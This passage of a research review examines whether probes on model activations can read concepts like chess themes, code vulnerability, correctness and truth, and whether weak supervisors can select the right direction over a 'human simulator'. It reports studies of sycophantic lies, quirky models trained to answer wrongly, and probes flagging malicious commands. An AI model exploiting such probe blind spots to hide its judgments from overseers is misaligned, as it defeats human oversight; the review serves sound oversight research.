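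AlphaZero's new concepts are defined only by their vectors, unlike "the program contains a backdoor", which has an independent definition. Researchers can therefore test whether a vector is useful, but not how accurately it captures its concept. This makes the chess results limited evidence for the assumption, used in proofs of weak-to-strong improvement, that a particular target has a direction.

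### Human concepts in later layers

Results for late layers were less favorable in another chess network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used the Strategic Test Suite, 1,500 positions that experts sorted by theme, such as knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight). For six themes, they trained probes to distinguish positions with the theme from those without it. Sparse linear probes reached about 80–85% accuracy on well-defined themes in the early layers. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually fallen to 50–65%, not far above chance if both kinds of position are equally common.

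Schut and colleagues' preprint reports 92% on the same test suite at AlphaZero's layer 19. The two results measure different things, so they need not contradict each other.

| | Schut and colleagues | Lomasov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AlphaZero, trained by self-play and used with search | Transformer that plays without search |
| Layer | 19, the end of the main body | 15 of 18 |
| Activations | 16,384 | 1,024 per token |
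| Themes | 14 | 6 |
| The score must separate | A preferred line from a worse line in the same position | Positions with the theme from positions without it |
| Result | 92% of held-out comparisons correct | 50–65% of positions correct |

The most important difference is probably what the score has to compare. Schut and colleagues chose worse lines that AlphaZero rated at least 0.2 lower, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. A direction for "this player is winning" could therefore satisfy most of the inequalities for every theme without representing any of the themes. That direction would not help distinguish a knight outpost from an open file, which Lomasov and colleagues require a probe to do.

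Two other results in the preprint fit this explanation. AlphaZero's layer 20 has only 64 activations and feeds the estimate of the game's result, yet its score on the themes was also 92%. When Schut and colleagues compared positions that rated high on one of Stockfish's measures with positions that didn't, only 73–77% of comparisons were correct in the late layers. That is much closer to what the transformer's probes achieved.

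Schut and colleagues also pushed AlphaZero's activations along each theme's direction and found that it could then solve more puzzles on that theme, especially with the directions that had scored best. The network evidently uses these directions. But a general direction for good play might have the same effect, so this result doesn't establish what the directions represent.

The transformer's lower scores have several possible causes. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that its later layers develop "alien" representations as they optimize for winning. A network may also stop storing a theme after using it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues could read Stockfish's measure of imbalance, which concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the end of its main body. AlphaZero's estimate of the game's result also hardly depended on imbalance. A fall in accuracy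 for human concepts does not show whether new concepts have replaced them, or whether any new concepts are represented linearly.

The probes may also have had too few examples, since the test suite has only 100 positions per theme. Lomasov and colleagues' most flexible probe, a small neural network that reads the activations at every token, scored 57–67% on standard chess, while the linear probes scored 71–86%. It had more information than the linear probes, so it probably did worse because it couldn't learn to use that information from so few positions. With so little data, the probes could also miss a direction that still exists in layer 15.

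Whatever the cause, a supervisor who wanted this transformer to recognize knight outposts would do better to start from an early layer than to retrain only the last one.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the directions still work in Chess960, where the pieces start on shuffled squares and memorized openings are useless. The transformer plays this variant much worse than standard chess. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions with the same six themes. Sparse probes trained on standard chess lost between 4 and 11 percentage points on these positions, somewhat less than the 10–20% reported in the paper's summary. Training probes on Chess960 positions alone did not help on average, though each theme had only 40 of them.

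### Better moves from a frozen network

A network can contain the information needed to choose a good move and still play a bad one. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied this in Maia-2, a transformer that predicts which move a person of a given Elo rating would play. Because the rating is an input, the same network can imitate a beginner or a strong amateur. The researchers asked whether it represents less about the position when it imitates a beginner.

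The researchers defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two valuable pieces at once. Most concern a single square, for example whether the piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Linear probes recovered these concepts with about 96% accuracy on average, and accuracy barely changed between the lowest rating and the highest. Probes trained at the highest rating still reached about 93% at the lowest without retraining, so the probes' directions stay largely the same across ratings.

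Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which scores each move with a weighted sum of 1,024 activations. They used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating and finds the best move at the highest. At ratings below 1200, the original network chose the best move in 14.4% of these positions, and with new final layers it did so in 82.8%. The rest of the network did not change, so the activations must already have contained enough information to choose the better moves. Final layers trained only on activations from the highest rating still reached 80.0%.

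This is close to the setting of Charikar and colleagues' theorem, but the labels here were correct moves, whereas a weak supervisor's labels would contain errors. The experiment therefore tests whether good answers are available in the activations, but not whether a supervisor could find them.

Selecting positions by concept may also have made the task easier. Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions where the best move deals with that concept. If the concept is a poorly defended piece on e5, many of the correct answers will capture on e5, and a final layer can improve just by favoring such captures. On positions chosen for other concepts, these layers did worse than the original final layer at all but the lowest ratings. Jiao and colleagues take this as evidence that each layer uses knowledge of its own concept, but layers that merely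 favored captures on one square would produce the same pattern.

More importantly for this question, the experiment doesn't test superhuman knowledge. Maia-2 learned from human games, and its ratings range from below 1100 to 2000 and above, far below the grandmasters in AlphaZero's study. A short program can check all 172 concepts, and none requires planning several moves ahead. Maia-2 also already solves every test position at its highest rating. A comparable test of superhuman knowledge would need positions that a network gets wrong at every setting, and a stronger program to supply the best moves.

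## Evidence from language models

Experiments with correct labels can test whether a language model has a direction for a concept, even one a weaker supervisor couldn't find. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's final layer using correct labels. On a subset of their language tasks, the probes averaged 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on a weak supervisor's labels before training the probes on correct labels, the probes averaged 78%.

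Burns and colleagues conclude that the answers to most of these tasks were not completely linear in the final layer. Training on faulty labels made them more linear, closing six points of the ten-point gap. Charikar and colleagues' theorem keeps the representation fixed, so it describes the model before this training, whose probes scored 72%. Fine-tuning can also teach a model to compute new things, so some of the gap may reflect information that was not in the original activations in any form. Burns and colleagues also probed only the final layer, although linear structure is often clearer in the middle of a network.

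The model's training text probably included answers to these tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge may be only latent, meaning that a model learns it without seeing anyone state it. Burns and colleagues tested latent knowledge with DINO, a method for training vision networks on images without labels. They trained linear probes on two frozen DINO networks to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. With correct labels, the probes were 63.7% and 74.9% accurate. With labels from AlexNet, an older classifier that was itself 56.6% accurate, they were 60.7% and 64.2% accurate. A network can therefore develop useful directions for categories that were never named in its training. But people chose ImageNet's categories and can recognize them, so the experiment doesn't test knowledge beyond human judgment.

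### Vulnerable code

Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on the code reviewer's problem in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*. They studied eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters, using paired versions of C code from before and after programmers fixed a reported vulnerability. Their main dataset has 1,618 pairs.

Linear probes that scored each piece of code on its own for vulnerability reached an AUROC of at most about 0.65. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen vulnerable example scores higher than a randomly chosen secure one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Vulnerable code was 20% longer on average, but removing the effect of length barely changed the result. Probes on the same activations were much better at telling two types of flaw apart, with a median AUROC of 0.88 when given only vulnerable code. These models evidently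 represent what a piece of code does much better than whether it is secure.

Comparing the two versions in a pair was also much easier. Melo and colleagues computed a direction by subtracting the average activations of the secure versions from those of the vulnerable ones. In up to 88% of pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than the secure version. As with AlphaZero's lines of play, a score can rank most pairs correctly even though no single threshold works for all of them. A reviewer could use the score to check whether an edit makes a program safer, but not to judge an unfamiliar program on its own.

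The proofs need the harder, absolute judgment. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width for vulnerable and secure code, 0.65 means that the two averages differ by only about 0.55 standard deviations. With secure code labeled 1 and vulnerable code −1, the best linear estimate from this score has a mean squared error of about 0.93, barely better than the error of 1 from always answering 0. If no other direction does better, ε is 0.93, and the approximate form of the theorem guarantees a gain only when the misfit exceeds 4ε, or about 3.7. A student that always answers 0 has an error of at most 1 when labels lie between −1 and 1, so the misfit can't exceed 1 and the theorem guarantees no gain here.

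*Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) reports better results for Python. Wiryadi trained linear probes on five open models, using functions with four types of flaw, such as database commands that an attacker can alter. On new projects with the same types of flaw, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.77–0.85 and an accuracy of 72–77%. The same models scored only 49–52% when asked directly whether a function was vulnerable.

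Wiryadi then tested the probes on 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities of other types. The probes ranked the vulnerable function above its fix in 61–67% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. The models' written verdicts were usually the same for both versions. Wiryadi also had the models reason first, then compared the probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no". This method did almost as well as the probes, whose advantage was statistically significant for only one model. In preliminary runs, probes for the types of flaw most common in C and C++ did no better than chance.

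The studies differ in ways that could explain why Wiryadi's probes did better on single functions and worse on pairs. Wiryadi's data cover four types of flaw, which may leave patterns that a probe can learn, while Melo and colleagues' data cover a wider range. Wiryadi also put all the code from each project in either the training or the test data. Melo and colleagues kept only the two versions of each example together, so their direction could have benefited from training on other code from the same projects as the test examples. They acknowledge another possible shortcut, that the direction may partly reflect how code changes whenever someone edits it.

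Linear probes may score low on these models because the models have not computed whether the code is safe, rather than because they represent vulnerability nonlinearly. Melo and colleagues also tried a small neural network as a probe, and it did no better than the linear one. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) likewise found no clear advantage for nonlinear probes.

Melo and colleagues suggest that their result explains why language models can discover unknown vulnerabilities while classifiers trained on their activations do poorly. But the discoveries they cite came from Claude Mythos Preview, and the models they probed were much smaller. A model that can find such vulnerabilities might also represent them differently.

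### Correct code

Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, compared models' activations for correct and incorrect solutions to the same programming tasks. The direction they derived from this comparison identified correct programs better than the models' own confidence did.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much the accuracy of linear directions for code correctness depends on the method and the data. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and labelled programs with automatic tests. Each direction had to pick the correct program from four candidates. One test set was BigCodeBench, whose tasks use external software libraries. Using the method that worked best on BigCodeBench, directions learned from other BigCodeBench tasks succeeded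 71–77% of the time. Directions learned from MBPP+, another set of Python problems, succeeded only 36% of the time for Mistral and 41% for CodeLlama and OpenCoder. Directions learned from artificial tasks succeeded 16–28% of the time across the four models, about as well as guessing.

Transfer to HumanEval, a set of short self-contained problems, worked much better. When the researchers read the last token, directions from MBPP+ scored 79% for Qwen and 71% for OpenCoder, slightly more than directions from HumanEval itself. For Mistral, the score fell from 65% to 55%. So the kind of program, as well as the model, affects whether correctness has a usable direction.

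The researchers suspected that their directions picked up irrelevant differences in style, so they also built pairs in which a small edit introduced the bug, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. On BigCodeBench, the direction from these artificial pairs separated them well but did not transfer to choosing among real candidates. Removing irrelevant differences from the training pairs was not enough to find a general direction for correctness.

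Other probes predict, before a model has written anything, whether it will succeed. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a model with 4 billion parameters on 444 programming tasks, or 0.84 after removing the effect of prompt length. Before generation, the activations depend only on the task, so the probe would give the same score whether a particular attempt succeeds or fails. It measures how likely the model is to solve the task rather than whether a given program is correct.

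Even this prediction becomes less linear when a model reasons at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that, for one setting of GPT-OSS-20B, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.64 and nonlinear probes 0.76. Unlike the vulnerability results, this gap suggests that the activations contain information no direction captures well.

### True and false claims

Probes for truth do much better than probes for safe code, at least on simple facts. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Sam Marks and Max Tegmark found directions that separated true from false statements across different topics and sentence structures. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) reused some of those statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and added harder ones. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

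Probes for single facts were almost perfect from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain statements ranked statements containing "not" almost exactly backwards. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. A supervisor who tested only plain statements could have chosen an early layer and found a direction whose meaning reversed on negated statements.

Probes also did worse when checking a statement took more steps. At layer 25, probes trained on statements about how many of five cities were in a country had an AUROC of 0.82 on such statements, but probes trained on the two-city version scored only 0.57 on them. Even a probe trained on equations with three arithmetic operations reached only 0.59 on such equations when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. Poulis and colleagues did not test whether the model could answer the questions itself,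 so these scores don't show that it represents the truth of such statements nonlinearly.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of claims on Llama-3.3-70B. The claims were true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or by common moral standards. At layer 33, probes for each kind had an AUROC above 0.95 on new statements of the same kind and transferred well to the other kinds.

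The same probes scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its earlier answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user. The labels in this test record whether the model gave in to the user rather than whether its answer is correct, so the low score is stronger evidence about detecting dishonesty than about detecting truth. Probes trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, including this one, so there was a direction that covered every case. Training on a single kind of statement did not find it.

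*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also found that truth probes generalize well, but Poulis and colleagues point out that the probes transferred less well to MMLU and TriviaQA, which ask harder questions on many subjects. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that common linear classifiers don't find reliable truth directions, and labels some statements "neither" true nor false. The "neither" label matters for the scientist's problem because a model may have no good grounds for accepting or rejecting an unsettled claim, and a probe with only two answers will still score it.

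### Whether experts could judge the labels

The studies measure success in different ways, so the table below compares each result with its own baseline. The baseline for AUROC is 0.5 unless the table lists another.

| Study | Models and layers | Source of labels | Baseline | Similar data | New data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | 8 models; best layers 7–27 | Reported flaws and their fixes | Chance | AUROC about 0.65 | 84% of pairs, across families of flaws |
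| Wiryadi | 5 models; layers 7–21 | Known flaws and their fixes | 49–52% when asked directly | 72–77% accuracy | 61–67% of pairs, for new types of flaw |
| Ribeiro and colleagues (BigCodeBench) | 4 models; layer chosen on separate tasks | Automatic tests | 25% by guessing | 71–77% | 36–41% for three models, from MBPP+ |
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B; last prompt token | Success of the model's own code | AUROC 0.66 from prompt length | AUROC 0.88 | Not reported |
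| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B; layer 25 | Known facts and arithmetic | Chance | AUROC 0.82 for five cities | AUROC 0.57, from two cities to five |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B; layer 33 | Accepted truths and falsehoods | Chance | AUROC above 0.95 | AUROC about 0.55 for sycophantic lies |

None of these studies shows that a label was beyond expert judgment when the model was trained. The factual statements are common knowledge or easy to check, and competent programmers can solve the coding tasks. Di Cicco's labels did not exist until the model had written its programs, but people could have guessed which tasks were hard.

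The vulnerabilities come closest to being concepts beyond a supervisor's understanding. The people who wrote and reviewed the code missed many of them until someone reported them, and some reports may have appeared after a model's training data ended. But in their main results, Melo and colleagues and Wiryadi don't separate these cases from older, widely discussed flaws. They also don't record which flaws an expert would have found when looking for them.

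### A test with labels that arrive later

Researchers could avoid this limit by using answers that were established only after the model was trained. These could be code flaws confirmed after the training data ended or, for scientific claims, completed replications or computer-checked mathematical proofs. Researchers would then have to separate the results for cases that experts had judged correctly from those for cases they had judged wrongly.

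Researchers could use the question "Can any input make this function write outside its allotted memory?" because a machine can check either answer. An input that triggers the error proves the function is unsafe, and a formal proof can show that no such input exists. Researchers would take a model with readable activations and collect functions for which the answer became known only after the model's training data ended. Experienced reviewers would have a day to judge each function before seeing the answers.

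The researchers would then choose 300 functions for each of four groups:

- unsafe functions that the reviewers caught
- unsafe functions that they missed
- safe functions that they approved
- safe functions that they wrongly rejected.

The four equal groups prevent a probe from scoring well just by tracking what people would believe. If the study used only functions that the reviewers had misjudged, the correct answer would always be the opposite of theirs, and a probe could score 100% by finding a direction for what people would believe and reversing it. With equal groups, that direction scores 50% whether or not it is reversed, because the reviewers' verdicts carry no information about the correct ones.

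The researchers would train a linear probe on the correct labels for all four groups, keeping each project's functions together in either the training set or the test set. They would choose the layer using only the training projects. By rotating which projects are held out, they could test the probe once on every function, including the 600 that the reviewers misjudged. If the probe classified 60% of those 600 correctly, the standard error would be about 2 percentage points, or somewhat more if its errors cluster by project.

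Several controls would help rule out other explanations. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) tests its probes on random noise and shuffled labels, which should give chance results, and on a feature that contains the answer, which should succeed. The vulnerability study could run the same tests. It should also control for length, as Melo and colleagues did, and include harmless edits so that the probe can't succeed by telling old code from new. A simple classifier given only the words in each function would show how well superficial patterns predict vulnerability. A comparison with flaws published before the training data ended would show how much the probe benefits from flaws the model may have read about.

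The model should also attempt each function itself, by producing either an input that triggers the error or a proof that none exists. If it can't do this even with plenty of time, a failed probe may mean only that the model never computed the answer. These invented results show how the measurements would work together:

| Linear probe, reviewers right | Linear probe, reviewers wrong | Nonlinear probe, reviewers wrong | Model's own attempts, reviewers wrong | Likely explanation |
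|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 76% | Usually succeed | A direction works beyond the reviewers' judgment |
| 80% | 52% | 74% | Usually succeed | The activations contain the answer, but not as a direction |
| 80% | 51% | 52% | Usually succeed | The model finds the answer only by working through the problem |
| 80% | 51% | 52% | Usually fail | The model probably doesn't compute the answer |

In the third case, the researchers could probe the model again after it has reasoned. By then the model may have written down its verdict, so the probe would have to do better than reading it.

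Even a clear success would cover only functions that someone could eventually determine to be flawed or not, so the test would exclude flaws too subtle for any available method to detect. The reviewers also understand what it means to write outside allotted memory, so the test concerns cases they misjudge rather than concepts they lack.

Scientific claims would be harder to test. A replication can fail because it had too few participants or used a slightly different method, so its result is less certain than a checked proof. But to use proofs as labels, researchers would need enough statements that mathematicians had misjudged, including false ones that had been disproved. *SciPredict* suggests the outcomes of experiments as another source of labels. Experts got most of these wrong, but so did the models, so there might be few cases in which a probe could find the correct answer in a model.

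A limited search found no such test for either code or scientific claims. One may exist in research on replication, forecasting or formal proofs, which the search barely covered.

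## Whether a supervisor's labels can pick out the right direction

Researchers who have correct labels can test whether a strong model has a direction for a concept, but a supervisor who needs the model's judgment lacks those labels for the cases that matter most. Suppose a direction separates safe programs of any length from unsafe ones. A reviewer can check only some programs, and many other directions may give the right answers on those. The supervisor will find the right direction only if training selects it over the others.

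### Two features that agree on all checkable code

Let a be 1 if a program has no exploitable flaw and −1 otherwise. Let b be 1 if the program contains no known flaw pattern and −1 otherwise. On code that a reviewer can check, a and b always agree. They differ on a long program whose flaw fits no known pattern, where a = −1 and b = 1. The reviewer would call that program safe, so a probe that reads b is a human simulator for this question.

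Suppose that the strong model's representation consists of two activations, a and 2b. A probe with weights w1 and w2 gives the score

w1·a + w2·2b.

Wherever a and b are equal, this score matches the labels exactly if w1 + 2w2 = 1. The weights (1, 0) satisfy the equation and read only a, but the weights (0, ½) also satisfy it and read only b. Training usually favors small weights. With squared error, gradient descent that starts from zero ends at the exact solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is (0.2, 0.4). The score is then

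0.2a + 0.8b.

For the program with the undescribed flaw this gives −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, so the probe calls it safe.

If the representation held 2a and b instead, the same labels would produce the score 0.8a + 0.2b, and the probe would detect the flaw. In general, if the model encodes a with strength α and b with strength β, the score is (α²a + β²b)/(α² + β²), which gives more weight to whichever feature the model encodes more strongly. Extra labels don't change this, because every program within the reviewer's range gives the same equation.

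One correct label from outside that range would be enough to identify the right direction. If someone shows that the program with a = −1 and b = 1 is unsafe, the probe must also satisfy −w1 + 2w2 = −1, and the only solution is (1, 0). But if the reviewer labels the program without help, they label it "safe", the second equation becomes −w1 + 2w2 = 1, and the only solution is (0, ½). In this example, a supervisor does worse by labeling programs beyond their competence than by leaving them unlabeled.

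Real layers leave far more weights undetermined. In the AlphaZero layer that Schut and colleagues searched, a probe's weights can change in 8,527 independent ways without changing its score on any position from the grandmasters' games. At least 412 of these changes would affect its scores on positions from AlphaZero's own games.

### Training on easy cases

A supervisor can follow this advice by labelling only easy cases and hoping that the resulting direction also works on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this with questions that ranged from third-grade science to college mathematics and physics. They mainly used Llama-2-70B, an open language model, and compared three accuracies on the hard questions: after training on easy questions, after training on hard ones, and with no training examples at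 all. Their measure is like the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiment, but the baseline is the model's own accuracy without training examples instead of a supervisor's:

(easy − none) / (hard − none).

In most of their experiments, the figure was between 70% and 100%. Several training methods gave similar results, including fitting linear probes to only 160 questions.

Easy questions even had an advantage when labels contained errors. Probes trained on high-school questions with 10% of the labels wrong did better on college questions than probes trained on college questions with 20% wrong. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When Hase and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap on college questions, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

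Hase and colleagues suggest that training on easy questions may lead the model to answer from a representation of truth that stays the same across subjects and levels of difficulty. Their tests can't distinguish that representation from one of what an expert would say, because they needed reliable human answers to score the hard questions, and truth and expert opinion almost always agree on questions with such answers. This is like testing the probe in the two-feature example on longer programs for which a and b are still equal. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions that people can't reliably answer with any amount of effort, such as unsolved scientific ones. They also could not rule out that the models had memorized some of the answers.

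In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned language models on 12 tasks to answer truthfully when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They then trained a probe on correct labels for Alice's easy questions, where the labels match both the correct answer and the answer the model will give. On Bob's hard questions, where those two answers differ, the best probing method recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, so it mostly followed the correct answer.

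In later layers, the probes sometimes followed the model's output instead. We would expect this from the two-feature example if the coming output dominates the activations near the end of the network. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest informative layer, the first at which a probe's margin over chance on familiar questions reaches 95% of its maximum. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, its margin is 0.40, and the rule selects the first layer to reach 0.88. A supervisor can apply this rule without labels for hard questions. But the rule helps only if the truth becomes readable in an earlier layer than the competing feature. Christiano and colleagues' example of a thief with a rigged camera shows how a prediction of people's beliefs could become readable before the truth does.

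The rival in this experiment is also artificial, because Bob's errors follow a rule that the model learned during brief fine-tuning. A model learns what people believe from most of its training text, so it may encode those beliefs much more strongly than Bob's rule. The fine-tuning also rewarded correct answers in Alice's contexts, which could have made the truth easier to read than in an ordinary model.

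A more recent result suggests that the easy cases used to train a probe can be very different from the hard cases it is applied to. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe only on true and false claims that one number is larger than another, then used it to rank sequences of computer commands as safe or malicious. The probe read the model's activations after a question asking whether the commands were suspicious, followed by "Yes" or "No". Its AUROC was 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

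Comparisons between numbers contain no patterns of malicious code, so this probe can't have learned such patterns from its labels. It must have found a direction that also reflects whether "Yes" is the right answer to a question about commands. This is strong evidence that simple labels can elicit a judgment on an unrelated subject. However, the dataset's creators knew which commands were malicious, so the result doesn't show whether the direction represents "malicious" or "malicious as far as people can tell".

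### Searching for logical consistency

Another approach chooses the direction without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, which uses the fact that a claim and its negation can't both be true. The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe can't succeed by reading the last word.

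A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true. If p⁺ is its probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimizes the average over all questions of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two answers of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss stays the same if the probe swaps true and false for every answer, so researchers need other evidence to tell which end of the direction means "true". According to Canavan and colleagues, the method did better on ten language datasets than asking the model directly.

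Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the test does not single out truth. Take any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and let the probe give p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is (h − h)² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such rules, and all of them have zero loss, including both "contains no exploitable flaw" and "contains no known flaw pattern".

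The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to express most of these rules, and training may not find the ones it can express. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. In one experiment, which tested whether probes could tell if a film review was positive, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly, and which ones did so depended only on their random starting weights.

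When the prompt for each review included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion regardless of the review. This resembles a human simulator, but Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes could simply be detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the prompt. In a third experiment, Alice never stated an opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the probes then predicted the wrong answers she would have given about companies.

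Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all of these experiments, so the right direction was available each time, but consistency was not enough to find it.

Farquhar and colleagues expect more elaborate consistency tests to fail in a similar way. Representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict human writing, and any coherent set of beliefs can pass a consistency test, whether or not it is true. Collin Burns argued in 2022 that there might be only a few such truth-like features, so people could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Its length may matter less than they suggest, since ten correct answers could single out one of 1,000 candidates if each answer eliminated half of those that remained. But those answers would have to be to questions on which the candidates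 disagree, and the supervisor doesn't know the correct answers to the most important of these.

It is also unclear how much work the consistency term does. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search made much the same predictions as a simpler method, which takes the difference between the "Yes" and "No" activations and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. They describe the simpler method as ignoring consistency entirely. EleutherAI, a research group that studies open language models, points out that this isn't quite right. If A and B are the scores of the two texts, then

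Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

A direction makes the left side large partly by giving the two texts opposite scores, which is a form of consistency. But EleutherAI varied the weight on each part separately, tested the resulting probes on Mallen and colleagues' models, and found that the consistency term made the average across layers worse, while the variance terms helped most. Requiring paraphrases to receive the same score added little. The best combinations reached an average AUROC of 0.648, barely more than the 0.63 from subtracting the average activations of false statements from those of true ones. EleutherAI called the project largely unsuccessful, though its probes used activations from a position that the fine-tuning had not covered.

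Choosing the direction of greatest variance favors strongly encoded features, just as preferring small weights does. Suppose that features a and b are each 1 for half of all programs and agree on 95% of them, and that the search uses the full range of programs, including those no reviewer can check. If the activations are a and 2b, the direction of greatest variance gives a score proportional to about 0.23a + b. The search includes programs on which the features differ, but without labels for them, the resulting score still depends mostly on b.

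### Labels that predict one another

In 2025, Wen and colleagues proposed internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels instead of a direction. As Canavan and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a set of true and false labels for a whole dataset that don't contradict one another, where the language model can predict each label from the others. Labels that follow no rule don't meet the predictability requirement, because the other examples don't help the model predict them. With small training sets, fine-tuning a model on labels from this search worked as well as fine-tuning it on correct labels.

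Any concept that the model can recognize reliably scores well on the condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model predicts each label for "no known flaw pattern" with 99% probability and each label for "no exploitable flaw" with 90%, because flaws without a known pattern are harder to recognize. For 100 programs, the logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −1.0 for the first set of labels and −10.5 for the second. The search would strongly favor the first set, even though the model also predicts the second set well.

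Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of failure with a method that needs less compute. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labels a set of examples over several rounds, and each round's prompt includes labels from the round before. In an earlier comparison, the resulting labels were about as accurate as those from Wen and colleagues' search. Canavan and colleagues also tested contrast-consistent search, the direction of greatest variance, and the probe trained on number comparisons.

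Canavan and colleagues first asked which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct, and gave one solution, chosen at random, an irrelevant feature. When the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points for most methods, and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement is the most prominent of these features to the model.

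Another test used political statements labelled both for accuracy and for political leaning. Every method mostly tracked leaning when the prompt asked about leaning, and nearly all of them still did when it asked about accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many high-variance directions.

Another problem is that most real code is harmless. When 99% or 100% of the command sequences available for training were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons, and only with the larger model. That probe was not trained on the commands, so their balance could not affect it. On mathematics, the label-free probes also did much worse when every training solution was correct. But they did as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, which Canavan and colleagues did not expect.

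The last test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions that have no agreed correct answer. A good method should give extreme scores to mathematical claims and intermediate scores to opinions, so nearly all of the variance should come from the mathematics. If the scores for opinions varied just as much, the mathematics would account for 50% of the variance. It accounted for less than 60% with every method that lacked correct labels for the task. A scientist who applied such a method to an unsettled claim could therefore get a confident score that reflects no knowledge.

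Canavan and colleagues also tried combining contrast-consistent search with labels for easy cases, and averaging over ensembles of up to 256 probes. Both approaches helped on some tests, but neither was reliable. The study did not include weak-to-strong fine-tuning, and some of its datasets are contrived, as they acknowledge.

In one respect, the tests are easier than the reviewer's problem. The irrelevant features were unrelated to the correct answers, so a probe that followed them was clearly inaccurate when checked against those answers. Known flaw patterns, by contrast, are closely related to real flaws. If a and b agree on 99% of programs, a probe that reads b is 99% accurate overall and correct on every program the reviewer can check, but it misses every flaw of an undescribed kind.

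### What success on a narrow dataset would imply

Some critics of automated ontology identification argue that a reliable method for extending concepts from easy cases would prove surprisingly much. Their argument concerns a reporter for yes-or-no questions. It assumes that people can answer every case in an easy set perfectly and can recognize which cases belong to the set. It then supposes that some training method always produces a reporter with two properties:

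- The reporter never answers "yes" when the correct answer is "no".
- It answers "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set.

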